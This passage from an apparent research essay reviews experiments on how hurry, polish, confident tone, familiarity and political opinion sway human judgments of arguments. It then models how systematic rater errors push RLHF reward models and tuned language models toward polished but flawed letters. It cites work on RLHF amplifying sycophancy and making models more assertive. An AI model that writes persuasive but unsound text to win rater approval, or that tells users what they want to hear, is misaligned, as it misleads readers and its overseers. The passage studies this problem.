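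Neither group was in much of a hurry, since the newsletter takes less than three minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Gienapp and colleagues' crowd workers, by contrast, had about seven seconds per pair to earn the advertised hourly rate. Albarracin and Wyer's experiments give some evidence about raters who work in a noisy household, but much less about raters who skim.

### What the large replications found

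Large replications have tested an effect closely related to that of distraction. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris selected students who scored high or low on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and had them read strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. High scorers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones more sharply. On the same theory, a rater who dislikes mental effort should judge arguments rather like a distracted rater.

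*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton et al., 2016) repeated this test with 2,365 students at universities in the United States and Canada. The students rated the strong arguments higher, but argument strength accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.033), compared with 59% in 1983. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 60% chance that a student who read the strong arguments would give a higher rating than one who read the weak arguments, compared with about 95% in the 1983 study.

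Enjoyment of thinking made no detectable difference (p = 0.72). Ebersole and colleagues used a shorter and less reliable questionnaire than the original 34-item scale, but they doubt that this alone would have hidden the effect in such a large sample. The original researchers had recruited only people with high or low scores, but the result was the same when Ebersole and colleagues kept only the top and bottom thirds.

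The task was also one of ten in a session of about half an hour, so the students may have paid less attention to the exam arguments than they would have in a dedicated experiment. That would make the study a weaker test of the theory, but it would also make the students fairly similar to crowd workers. In that case, the weak overall effect of argument strength is the more worrying result for preference data, because it suggests that people working through a batch of unrelated tasks distinguish good arguments from bad ones only slightly.

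Petty and Cacioppo argued that the Many Labs 3 replication had methodological limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) found with a revised procedure that people who enjoyed thinking distinguished strong arguments from weak ones more sharply, as expected. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated that test at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the effect, but it was much smaller than in the 2017 study by Luttrell and colleagues. The variation it explained was about 2.5% of the variation the statistical model left unexplained (f² = 0.025, 95% interval 0.006 to 0.056). The team could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3 (p = 0.135). The effect is probably real but small, and researchers still cannot say with confidence why the nine-site study found it and Many Labs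 3 did not.

Both teams compared people who differ in how much they enjoy thinking, and neither team distracted or rushed anyone. Their results make the very large effects in the early experiments harder to trust, but they don't refute the 1976 distraction finding.

### What made the strong arguments strong

These experiments show less about reasoning than the word "strong" suggests, because researchers often chose the arguments by readers' reactions rather than by the arguments' logic. Areni and Lutz (1988) tested this kind of material experimentally in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*. They concluded that Petty, Cacioppo and their associates had confounded an argument's strength with its valence, roughly how good or bad its content seems to the reader.

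Students could prefer a strong exam newsletter to a weak one without checking whether either supported its claims. One strong version promised higher starting salaries, a better reputation for the university and no more final exams for seniors. One weak version said that the exams would improve performance by making students more anxious. A student could prefer the first because higher salaries are more appealing than anxiety.

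Albarracin and Wyer's figures suggest how large the confound was. Undistracted students who had five minutes rated the strong newsletter's consequences 4.33 points more desirable than the weak newsletter's, but only 2.08 points more likely. Both scales span ten points, so the newsletters differed about twice as much in how attractive their promises were as in how believable they were. Likelihood is closer to soundness than desirability is, but a reader can still find a consequence likely for reasons unrelated to the argument.

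The two texts about Mill Lane both promise fewer injuries outside a school, but they differ in whether the evidence shows that closing the road would achieve this. A rater therefore can't choose between them by asking which consequence sounds nicer. Hurry might impair raters' judgment more here than in the experiments with exam newsletters, because comparing trends before and after a closure takes more attention than noticing an unpleasant promise. It might also impair their judgment less, if most people miss this kind of flaw even when they read carefully. We can't tell from the exam experiments which is more likely.

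### Time limits with clearer standards

Logic puzzles avoid this problem because the form of the argument determines the correct answer. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, describe an experiment in which Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked people whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In one problem, the premises were that no healthy people are unhappy and that some astronauts are unhappy. The conclusion that some astronauts are not healthy is valid but hard to believe, while the conclusion that some healthy people are not astronauts is invalid but obviously true. When people had to answer quickly, they accepted more invalid but believable conclusions than valid but unbelievable ones. With unlimited time, they gave more correct answers.

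This is the section's clearest evidence that time pressure can cause systematic errors, not just careless ones. But the misleading cue was how believable the conclusion was, which cannot favour either text in a conflict pair because both share the same conclusion. Persuasive writing also rarely takes the form of a syllogism.

Hornikx and colleagues tested everyday arguments about consequences. They wrote 24 claims, such as a proposal to subsidise eco-friendly washing machines, and supported each with four versions of an argument. The versions differed in the size of the promised benefit and the quality of the evidence for it. For example, some cited an impartial expert and others a manufacturer with an interest in the claim. The arguments averaged about 33 words, including the claim.

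The 121 participants first said how far they agreed with eight claims. They then had 100 seconds to classify eight other arguments as strong or weak, and finally rated eight more on several questions without a time limit. Under time pressure, they classified 61% of the arguments with better evidence as strong, and 54% of those with worse evidence. So they were still sensitive to evidence with about 12 seconds per argument, but the difference was small.

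Without a time limit, the quality of the evidence affected ratings more than the size of the benefit did (eta squared of 0.50 against 0.34), but with a time limit it affected them less (0.16 against 0.26). Hurried readers might still notice an attractive promise but pay less attention to its support, which would produce this pattern. However, the timed task also replaced a detailed scale with a choice between two keys, and participants always did it before the untimed one, so the difference in effects may have nothing to do with time.

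An argument's timed score was almost unrelated to its untimed score (correlation of −0.135). Hornikx and colleagues concluded that their timed measure was not valid. But the correlation could equally be low because only about five people judged each argument in each task, and five yes-or-no answers give a very rough score.

Without a time limit, people in the study noticed that some arguments were better but were no more inclined to agree with their claims. Attitude change and quality ratings therefore need separate treatment. Average ratings of argument strength ranged from 3.93 for the version with the smaller benefit and worse evidence to 4.47 for the version with the larger benefit and better evidence. Average agreement with the claims ranged only from 4.80 to 4.92 on a scale of the same length. Other experiments have found effects on agreement, so the lack of one here may be unusual.

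A preference label is usually closer to a rating of quality than to a change of attitude. The collapse that Petty and colleagues found in 1976 concerned agreement with a proposal, and a rater asked to compare two arguments might have distinguished them better. However, the students in Many Labs 3 rated argument quality directly and still barely distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. Instructions also matter, because a rater asked which letter is more convincing may report which one moved them, and the attitude experiments are then more relevant.

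### Asking people to think harder

Developers could try the simple remedy of telling raters to think carefully. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, tested such an instruction on fallacies that three specialists had screened independently. One example was that cat owners are more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress. The 58 Finnish participants classified 60 arguments as strong or weak. They were then told either to follow their first impressions or to respond as reasonably and carefully as they could, and classified another 60.

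People told to follow their first impressions became about a third faster, while those told to be careful slowed down by only about 6%. The researchers measured accuracy with d-prime, which measures how well people separate sound arguments from fallacies, regardless of their general tendency to answer "strong". D-prime fell by 0.13 in the fast group and rose by 0.03 in the careful group, a difference well within the range of chance.

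Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri also recorded the path of the cursor, on the theory that when people change their minds, it will drift towards one answer before they choose the other. Instructions to answer carefully produced no more of these detours than instructions to answer fast. Cursors strayed furthest towards the opposite answer when people made a mistake, as if they partly recognised the right one. The researchers suggest that many people have learnt to recognise common fallacies intuitively, without first having to overcome an attraction to them.

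This result is hopeful for hurried raters, but the study gives it limited support. The participants made so few errors that more thinking could hardly have helped, and the researchers warn of a possible ceiling effect. The sample was also so small that the results are compatible with a fair-sized loss of accuracy in the fast group. The fallacies were short and bare, and should be easier to notice than a flaw hidden in a smooth letter to a council. About a third of the participants also said they already knew something about analysing arguments.

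Correct answers typically took about 8 seconds and errors about 12. Discarding the fastest responses as hasty would therefore have removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. Raters may answer quickly because they skipped the text or because the answer was obvious.

The 2024 follow-up, *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, used a more typical crowd: 249 British workers on the platform Prolific. They judged 48 short arguments about the death penalty, climate change and compensation for victims of online fraud. Half of the arguments met the criteria for a strong argument of their type and half violated them. Workers were right 81% of the time when their opinion on the issue favoured the correct answer, and 47% when it favoured the wrong one. They rated 42% of the weak arguments for their own side as strong, and recognised only 36% of the strong arguments for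 the other side.

When opinion and argument strength conflicted, wrong answers took about as long as correct ones, with medians of 4.8 and 4.9 seconds. The researchers see this as evidence that people can sometimes judge an argument correctly without slowly correcting their first reaction. But they set no time limit, so they could not test whether hurry causes errors. Some workers may not have read the arguments, since nearly a quarter of the responses took a second or less, which is too short to read an average of 137 characters. Removing those responses changed the results very little.

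More thought may even strengthen a bias. The same follow-up cites work by Bago and colleagues, who found that people with more chance to deliberate judged texts about climate change more in line with their existing beliefs. Deliberation can help a rater excuse a text they already like as well as find flaws.

In preference data for persuasive writing, both responses usually argue for the side the prompt requested, so a rater's opinion doesn't directly favour either one. It could still make the rater lenient towards both. Someone who drives past a school every day and hates the traffic might accept the evidence from Harwick without examining it, and would then choose between the responses by their prose alone.

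### Easy reading under a deadline

The experiments so far varied the arguments but mostly not the wording. Research on repeated statements comes closer to testing fluency, because people read a statement more easily the second time and also tend to believe it more. If hurried people rely more on ease of reading, a deadline should strengthen the effect of repetition on belief.

In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, 70 people first saw a list of trivia statements, including the claim that a wombat takes 14 days to digest a meal. They later judged a mix of these statements and new ones as true or false. Everyone had three seconds to read each statement. One group then had 650 milliseconds to answer, and the other could take as long as it liked. People judged 61% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. The deadline made no difference to this effect. The hurried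 group judged 62.2% of the repeated statements true, and the unhurried group 60.7%.

This is weak evidence against the prediction that easy text sways readers more when they are hurried. The researchers chose statements whose truth people would not know, so even the unhurried group had little to reason with. Time might matter more to a rater comparing two letters, who can find the flaw by reading closely. Another team found a slightly larger effect of repetition among people who were under a memory load and told to answer intuitively than among people who had no memory load and were told to be careful (1.4 points against 1.1 on a seven-point scale). Repetition is also only one way to make a text easier to process, and a repeated statement is not necessarily well written.

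No published experiment appears to have varied soundness, fluency and time limits together for people rating AI-written text. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers but did not vary that limit.

The missing experiment could use ordinary methods. A researcher could write each of the two Mill Lane arguments in a plain and a polished style, then randomly assign raters to compare pairs of the four texts for either three minutes or twenty seconds, which is too short to read both texts properly. If hurry only weakens raters' grasp of the reasoning, hurried raters will choose the polished, flawed text over the plain, sound one more often, but their preference for polish between two equally sound texts will stay the same. If hurry also makes polish count for more, that preference will grow too.

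## Experiments that vary the wording of an argument

Raters with plenty of time can still choose the wrong letter. They may trust a confident tone, or prefer an argument because it sounds familiar, looks technical or agrees with their own opinion. Several experiments have tested these cues without a time limit. Some resemble ordinary preference rating more closely than the experiments with café noise do, but they often changed a text's claims as well as its wording, which makes the effect of style harder to isolate.

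### What an overall score captures

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd raters judge news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions written by language models. The models, from about 2023, are now several generations old, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest, but the raters' habits have probably changed less.

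In the first of two studies, one group of raters checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance, factual mistakes and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information in the request. A separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most. Factual mistakes and inconsistency lowered it much less, so an output could contain either and still score well. Four kinds of error, including bad grammar and harmful content, made no difference, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, too few for a fair test.

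The raters were paying attention. Some pairs included a response that the same model had written to a different request, and raters scored that response lower in over 97% of these pairs. But anyone can notice this kind of mismatch by reading a few lines, so passing this check is poor evidence that a rater would notice a faulty step in an argument.

Raters also marked the misplaced responses as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of it. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impressions of a response influence their answers to the detailed questions. If so, a rater who enjoys a letter's prose might also give it a high mark for reasoning, which is one possible explanation for the correlation between logic and style scores in Gienapp and colleagues' data.

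Asking raters about errors before they give an overall score might help. Raters who had checked for errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than the scores of raters who had not seen the error list. This difference may partly reflect how the comparison was made, because the first group's scores were compared with their own error marks and the second group's with other people's. A person's judgments usually match each other better than they match someone else's.

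### Confident and cautious answers

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously and uncertainly, to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use short and simple words, or to use long words and technical terms. A baseline set had no such instruction. Three separate groups of crowd raters judged the resulting 1,500 outputs for overall quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

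The main comparison excludes refusals because the models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the crowd and the researchers found two of the errors.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
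| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The researchers found factual errors about half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the crowd found them about three times as often. The crowd found errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers and only 9% of it in assertive ones.

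The researchers' rough percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. This difference could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't establish that the assertive answers were less accurate. It is safer to conclude that the crowd saw fewer errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers' checks give no sign that those answers contained fewer.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain what the crowd missed. To notice an inconsistency, raters only had to compare the answer with the request on the same screen, yet the crowd reported inconsistency in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers in 19.3%. To notice repetition, they only had to read the whole answer, but the crowd reported it in 1.2% and the researchers in 10.5%.

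Lack of time may explain some of it. Raters had no deadline, but they earned £0.60 per pair and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than about 2 minutes 46 seconds on each pair. In that time, they had to read a request and two answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error, and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

Combining the ratings probably made the crowd look worse at spotting errors, and the effect of tone look larger, than individual raters' judgments would. In the first study, Hosking and colleagues counted an error when most of an output's four raters marked it, and half an error when the raters split evenly. The second study had a similar setup. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing an error in a cautious answer and a 10% chance in an assertive one. Under this rule, the researchers would record about 22% of the errors in cautious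 answers and 3% in assertive ones. A threefold difference in how often each rater notices errors would become a nearly eightfold difference in the results.

In this study, long words and technical terms did not hinder fact-checking as much as a confident tone did. The crowd reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, and the researchers found, if anything, fewer errors in the complex ones.

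The study has three limitations that matter for persuasive writing. First, the researchers served as their own experts. They knew what they expected to find and could presumably recognise an assertive answer, so they may have checked those answers more closely. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it did not know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd was therefore comparing answers that differed in content as well as tone.

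The most important limitation is that none of the ten categories covers a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The letter about Harwick would probably pass every check, because its figures are right but the writer draws the wrong conclusion from them. Hosking and colleagues mention related work by Si and colleagues, who found that people can rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but incorrect. Incorrect explanations differ from those with true premises and a bad inference, which raters can't catch by looking up facts.

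Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. The correlation with assertiveness overstates how much an assertive tone improves a score. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people who think an answer is good tend to call it persuasive. Hosking and colleagues also point out that better answers may sound more assertive. When they instructed the models to be more assertive, perceived quality rose only slightly. It fell by more when answers were cautious, and those answers received the lowest scores.

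That should worry developers who want models to admit uncertainty. The plain letter about Mill Lane makes no sweeping claims, and adding that keener towns may have closed their roads first would make it more honest and less assertive. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which was tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models' training was not directly comparable.

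### Arguments that readers have seen before

*The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) gave readers reasoning to judge, which the trivia experiments on repetition did not. It used arguments for comprehensive exams, similar to the arguments in the distraction studies.

In the first experiment, 39 students saw either weak or strong arguments, each for six seconds. They then rated how much they agreed with these arguments and with new ones of the same strength, on a seven-point scale. Half believed that their own university might introduce the exams, while the others believed that the plan concerned a distant university and would not affect them.

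Students with nothing at stake agreed more with repeated arguments than with new ones (4.57 against 3.78), and the increase was similar for weak and strong arguments. Students who expected to take the exams also agreed more with strong arguments when they were repeated (5.17 against 4.32), but not with weak ones (3.20 against 3.34). Having a reason to care apparently kept repetition from making weak arguments more persuasive to them.

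A second experiment, with 52 students, produced a similar pattern. Among students with nothing at stake, repeating an argument raised agreement by 0.47 points on a six-point scale, nearly as much as making it strong instead of weak (0.49). In the first experiment, strength had about twice as much effect as repetition.

To separate the two influences, Moons and colleagues adapted a method from memory research. They assumed that a reader either evaluates an argument's content, with probability C, or does not. Readers who evaluate it accept strong arguments and reject weak ones. Readers who do not evaluate it accept any argument with probability F, which rises if the argument feels familiar. This gives two equations:

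P(agree with a strong argument) = C + F × (1 − C)

P(agree with a weak argument) = F × (1 − C)

C is the first minus the second, and F is the second divided by 1 − C. C averaged 0.16 among students with nothing at stake and 0.32 among the others. Repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67 and had no detectable effect on C.

These averages imply that repetition raises acceptance of weak arguments from 47% to 56% when C is 0.16, and from 38% to 46% when C is 0.32. So the model implies that motivated readers accept fewer weak arguments but are still somewhat influenced by familiarity, although their agreement ratings showed no clear effect. The third experiment, with 83 students, also suggested that careful evaluation reduces but doesn't eliminate the advantage that familiarity gives weak arguments.

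A low C in the model can mean either that readers did not think or that they thought hard and disagreed with the researchers about which arguments were weak. To address this problem, Moons and colleagues classified each argument in the third experiment by the student's own first verdict. On a second viewing, students with nothing at stake accepted 28% of the arguments they had initially rejected, while students with something at stake accepted 17%. Carelessness alone should also have made the students with nothing at stake drop more of the arguments they had initially accepted, but both groups kept about 78% of those.

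As in the distraction studies, "strong" and "weak" described readers' reactions, not the arguments' logic, and repetition differs from polish. But crowd raters resemble the students who had nothing at stake, and they may read hundreds of answers from the same model, including phrases that model uses often. Moons and colleagues cite earlier work in which a statement about the Statue of Liberty seemed truer to people who had already seen only the words "Statue of Liberty". If both responses in a pair use the same familiar phrases, the effect of familiarity should largely cancel out. It could matter more when a developer compares a model the raters are used to with a new one.

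### Technical detail and anecdotes

A writer can also make a bad explanation look better by adding true information that explains nothing. If the letter about Harwick included a paragraph on braking distances and reaction times, it would sound more scientific, but a reader still couldn't tell whether injuries fell because of the closure or the cameras.

Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, describe an experiment in which Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor took good explanations of scientific phenomena from textbooks and other researchers and had experts check them. They made bad versions by replacing the key explanatory information with circular restatements or with information that explained nothing. They also varied whether an explanation referred to more fundamental processes, for example by mentioning brain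 cells in an explanation of memory.

People preferred explanations with this extra information even though it was logically irrelevant, but they could still clearly distinguish the good explanations from the bad ones. A reader can value both an explanation and the irrelevant scientific information added to it. That information could change a preference label if the worse text has more of it and raters give it enough credit relative to the reasoning.

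Some surface features seem to make no difference. In an experiment described in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, people read popular accounts of flawed studies about learning, such as one on taking an exam in a tidy classroom and another on exercising while learning. Adding an anecdote to the accounts changed neither people's ratings of the evidence nor their willingness to adopt the advice.

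The same experiment showed that people can notice a flaw in a study and still be willing to follow its advice. Participants rated the evidence in the tidy-classroom study lower than that in the exercise study and were more likely to spot its flaws, yet they were more willing to tidy the classroom than to exercise. Perhaps tidying seemed like a good idea, or an easy one. Two raters who notice the same flaw may therefore give different labels if one is asked which letter makes the better case and the other is asked which letter they would act on.

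### The reader's own opinion

Raters' political opinions, like style, can compete with reasoning. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports on three experiments that Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann published in *Cognition*. Participants said how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated the quality of an argument about each. The good arguments offered strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

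In the first experiment, participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with an argument affected ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did. Asking for opinions first might have encouraged participants to rely on them, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their opinions. The results were the same.

The third experiment compared two kinds of bad argument. Inconsistent arguments gave some evidence for the conclusion and some against it, while appeals to authority relied on the endorsement of a well-known person or organisation. Deans-Browne and colleagues give detailed figures for an experiment with much the same design, in which 152 Americans rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, which scored 0.66 points higher than appeals to authority.

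Opinion affected ratings more than any of these differences did, if one compares people at opposite extremes. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed an argument's rating by about 0.325 points, so raters at opposite ends would differ by about 1.95 points, compared with a gap of 1.45 points between good arguments and appeals to authority. But few pairs of raters are that far apart, and two people one step either side of neutral would differ by only 0.65 points. Whether opinion matters more than quality therefore depends on how strongly people disagree and how bad the bad arguments are.

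The inconsistent arguments in the *Cognition* experiments provide the clearest evidence that opinion affected the ratings. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions. According to Hedrih, left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster about 840 adults in the United Kingdom, shows a similar pattern. Supporters and opponents of immigration rated identical arguments differently, each group favouring its own side.

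Deans-Browne and colleagues detected no interaction between opinion and type of argument; agreement raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. This may be the more useful result for preference data, because it suggests that when two letters argue for the same side, a rater's opinion should raise both scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The result counts against the worry that agreement makes raters stop checking the evidence, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest interaction.

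The answer may also depend on the statistical method. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reduced the ratings to two categories and analyzed them with signal detection, the method behind the d-prime measure in Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri's experiment. They found that people with stronger beliefs were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. If that is right, the less reliable raters may be those who have never thought about school streets and don't care about them. In any case, a rater's opinion can't cancel out when the two responses being compared take opposite sides.

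Readers preferred the inconsistent arguments to the appeals to authority, which is hard to explain if readers simply reward easy prose. An appeal to authority is easy to follow, whereas one of the inconsistent arguments confusingly defended legal abortion while asserting in the middle that abortion treats human lives as disposable. Deans-Browne and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the inconsistencies because the individual pieces of evidence were strong. The experiment did not measure ease of reading, and some participants may have disliked the particular politicians and celebrities in the appeals to authority. Still, the result suggests that readers credited each piece of evidence separately and paid less attention to whether the pieces fitted together, much as Albarracin and Wyer proposed for distracted readers.

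### When easy reading is a useful sign

Hoeken, Fikkers and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Perceived Convincingness Model* that ease of reading can help as well as hinder good judgment. In their theory, people judge how convincing a message is partly by how smoothly they process it and how strong an emotion it produces. If these experiences come from processing the arguments themselves, they can be crude but relevant indicators that the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A person deciding whether to follow some advice may then be rational to trust their feelings.

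Flaws in an argument can make the text harder to read. A premise that conflicts with what the reader knows will jar, and a missing step will make the reader stop and go back. Writers also have to understand their own argument before they can explain it clearly, so confused thinking often produces unclear prose. The correlation between logic and style scores in Gienapp and colleagues' data fits this view but doesn't prove it.

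The source of the ease is crucial. In the experiments by Moons and colleagues, the ease came from having read a sentence before, which is no evidence that the sentence is true. A reader who mistook this ease for that of following a good argument would be misled.

Ease of reading also loses its value as a sign of sound reasoning if writers can polish their prose without improving the argument. Suppose half of the letters a council receives are sound, and 70% of the sound letters and 40% of the flawed ones read easily. A letter that reads easily then has about a 64% chance of being sound (0.70 ÷ 1.10), so a councillor who goes by the prose does better than one who tosses a coin. Now suppose everyone runs their letter through a language model, and 95% of both kinds read easily. The chance that an easy letter is sound falls to 50%, so going by the prose no longer helps the councillor.

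The chance that an easy-to-read letter is sound could fall further if sound arguments are harder to make readable. Qualifications, comparison groups and answers to objections make a letter longer and harder to read. If only 80% of the sound letters were easy to read after editing, compared with 95% of the flawed ones, an easy-to-read letter would have a 46% chance of being sound. A councillor who judged soundness by ease of reading would then do slightly worse than chance.

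A defender of the model could reply that editing improves sentences but not inferences, so readers will still notice a bad argument however well it is phrased. This is probably true of some flaws. For example, a reader may well feel that something is wrong with an elegantly worded non sequitur before being able to say what.

But when the flaw is an omission, the text has no awkward passage for the reader to notice. The conclusion of the letter about Harwick seems to follow because nothing prompts the reader to ask what would have happened without the closure. The plain letter answers that question, which makes it harder to read.

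## What theory predicts when rater errors train a reward model

No experiment has measured how many raters would choose the letter about Harwick over the plain one. But we can use invented numbers to work out what a reward model would learn from a given pool of raters, and what a language model tuned on its scores would then write. Both depend less on how many errors the raters make than on whether those errors favor the same kind of letter.

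### The Bradley–Terry formula

With r for a response's score, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that best explain the recorded labels. If raters choose A over B in a share p of their labels, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

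The same formula can describe a rater who responds to two cues:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(b_s × difference in soundness + b_f × difference in fluency)

The weights b_s and b_f are how much a rater credits soundness and fluency. Suppose the plain letter in the school-street pair is one unit sounder and one unit less fluent than the letter about Harwick. Suppose also that attentive raters have b_s = 2 and b_f = 0.5, while hurried raters have b_s = 0.5 and b_f = 1.5. These weights are invented and differ from those in the earlier example about distraction. Attentive raters then score the plain letter 1.5 points higher and choose it 82% of the time. Hurried raters score it one point lower and choose it 27% of the time.

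### Random errors and errors that lean one way

If a faulty interface flips 20% of the attentive raters' labels at random, the plain letter's share falls from 82% to 69%, because it keeps four fifths of its 82% and gains one fifth of the other letter's 18%. The learned score gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.8, but the plain letter stays ahead, as it would at any random flip rate below 50%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general version of this. If the noise in raters' judgments has the same well-behaved distribution for every response, Bradley–Terry training still ranks the responses by their average value to the raters. Results from deliberately corrupted data are similar. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell only from 80% to 76% when the share of random labels in its training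 data rose from 25% to 50%.

Even a lot of random noise would leave the plain letter ahead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, are noisy. If 39% of attentive raters' labels were flipped at random, the labels would still favour the plain letter 57% of the time. But hurried raters make errors mainly where polish and reasoning conflict, so their errors depend on the item. The same paper describes this kind of noise as an open problem.

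If the interface works but some raters are hurried, the plain letter's 82% falls by about 0.55 points for each percentage point of hurried raters in the pool. The two letters tie when hurried raters make up about 58% of the pool, and beyond that the reward model scores the flawed letter higher.

On this pair, errors from a smaller group of hurried raters can be indistinguishable from random noise. The table adds a second, ordinary pair, in which the letter with the sound argument is also more fluent, by the same margins.

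| Labels | Sound, plain letter beats flawed, polished one | Learned score gap for that pair | Sound, polished letter beats flawed, plain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive raters only | 82% | 1.5 | 92% |
| Attentive raters, 20% of labels flipped | 69% | 0.8 | 75% |
| 23% hurried raters | 69% | 0.8 | 91% |
| 70% hurried raters | 43% | −0.3 | 89% |

Random flips do obvious damage on the ordinary pair, but hurried raters do almost none. A developer whose data are mostly ordinary pairs could therefore see nothing wrong with the labels even if 70% of the raters were hurried.

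Some evidence from real data suggests that unreliable raters err in a consistent direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is systematic. But people who click at random on such a scale average about 50, so removing them can move an average even if they favor neither end of the scale. The ratings also concerned harm, which people may disagree about for different reasons than they disagree about letters to a council.

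### Five votes instead of one

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority's choice. If each of five independent raters chooses the sound letter with probability p, the majority chooses it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For the attentive raters with the faulty interface, p is 0.69 and the majority is right 82% of the time, so voting makes up for some of the flipped labels. For hurried raters, p is 0.27 and the majority is right only about 12% of the time.

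Training on those majority choices would also make the reward model's error larger. A single hurried rater's labels imply a gap of 1 point in favour of the flawed letter, while the majority's imply a gap of nearly 2. Training on the individual labels avoids this exaggeration, but the model still favours the flawed letter. Voting doesn't move the 58% tipping point, provided the five raters are drawn at random from the pool, but it makes the result more lopsided on both sides of that point.

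### From a small lean to a habit

Tuning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model maximises:

average score − λ × drift

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the responses the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

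new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ λ)

In the pool with 70% hurried raters, the labels put the flawed letter 0.27 points ahead. If a language model originally writes each letter half the time, tuning it with λ = 1 makes it write the flawed letter 57% of the time, which is also the share of labels that favor that letter. With λ = 0.1, it writes the flawed letter 94% of the time. Some developers skip this kind of tuning and have the original model write several drafts, then keep the one that scores highest. With four drafts, they would also keep the flawed letter 94% of the time, because they would keep the sound one only if all four drafts were sound. That percentage would be the same however small the gap was.

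Random errors do much less harm. If a fifth of the attentive raters' labels are flipped at random, the plain letter still leads by 0.8 points, and a model tuned with λ = 0.1 produces it more than 99.9% of the time. Strong tuning can therefore nearly erase the effect of random errors, but it also makes the model almost always follow a modest bias that raters share.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process in general. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their first theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, including a flag for "polished but flawed". They prove that

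change in the flagged share = covariance(flag, e^(score ÷ λ)) ÷ average of e^(score ÷ λ)

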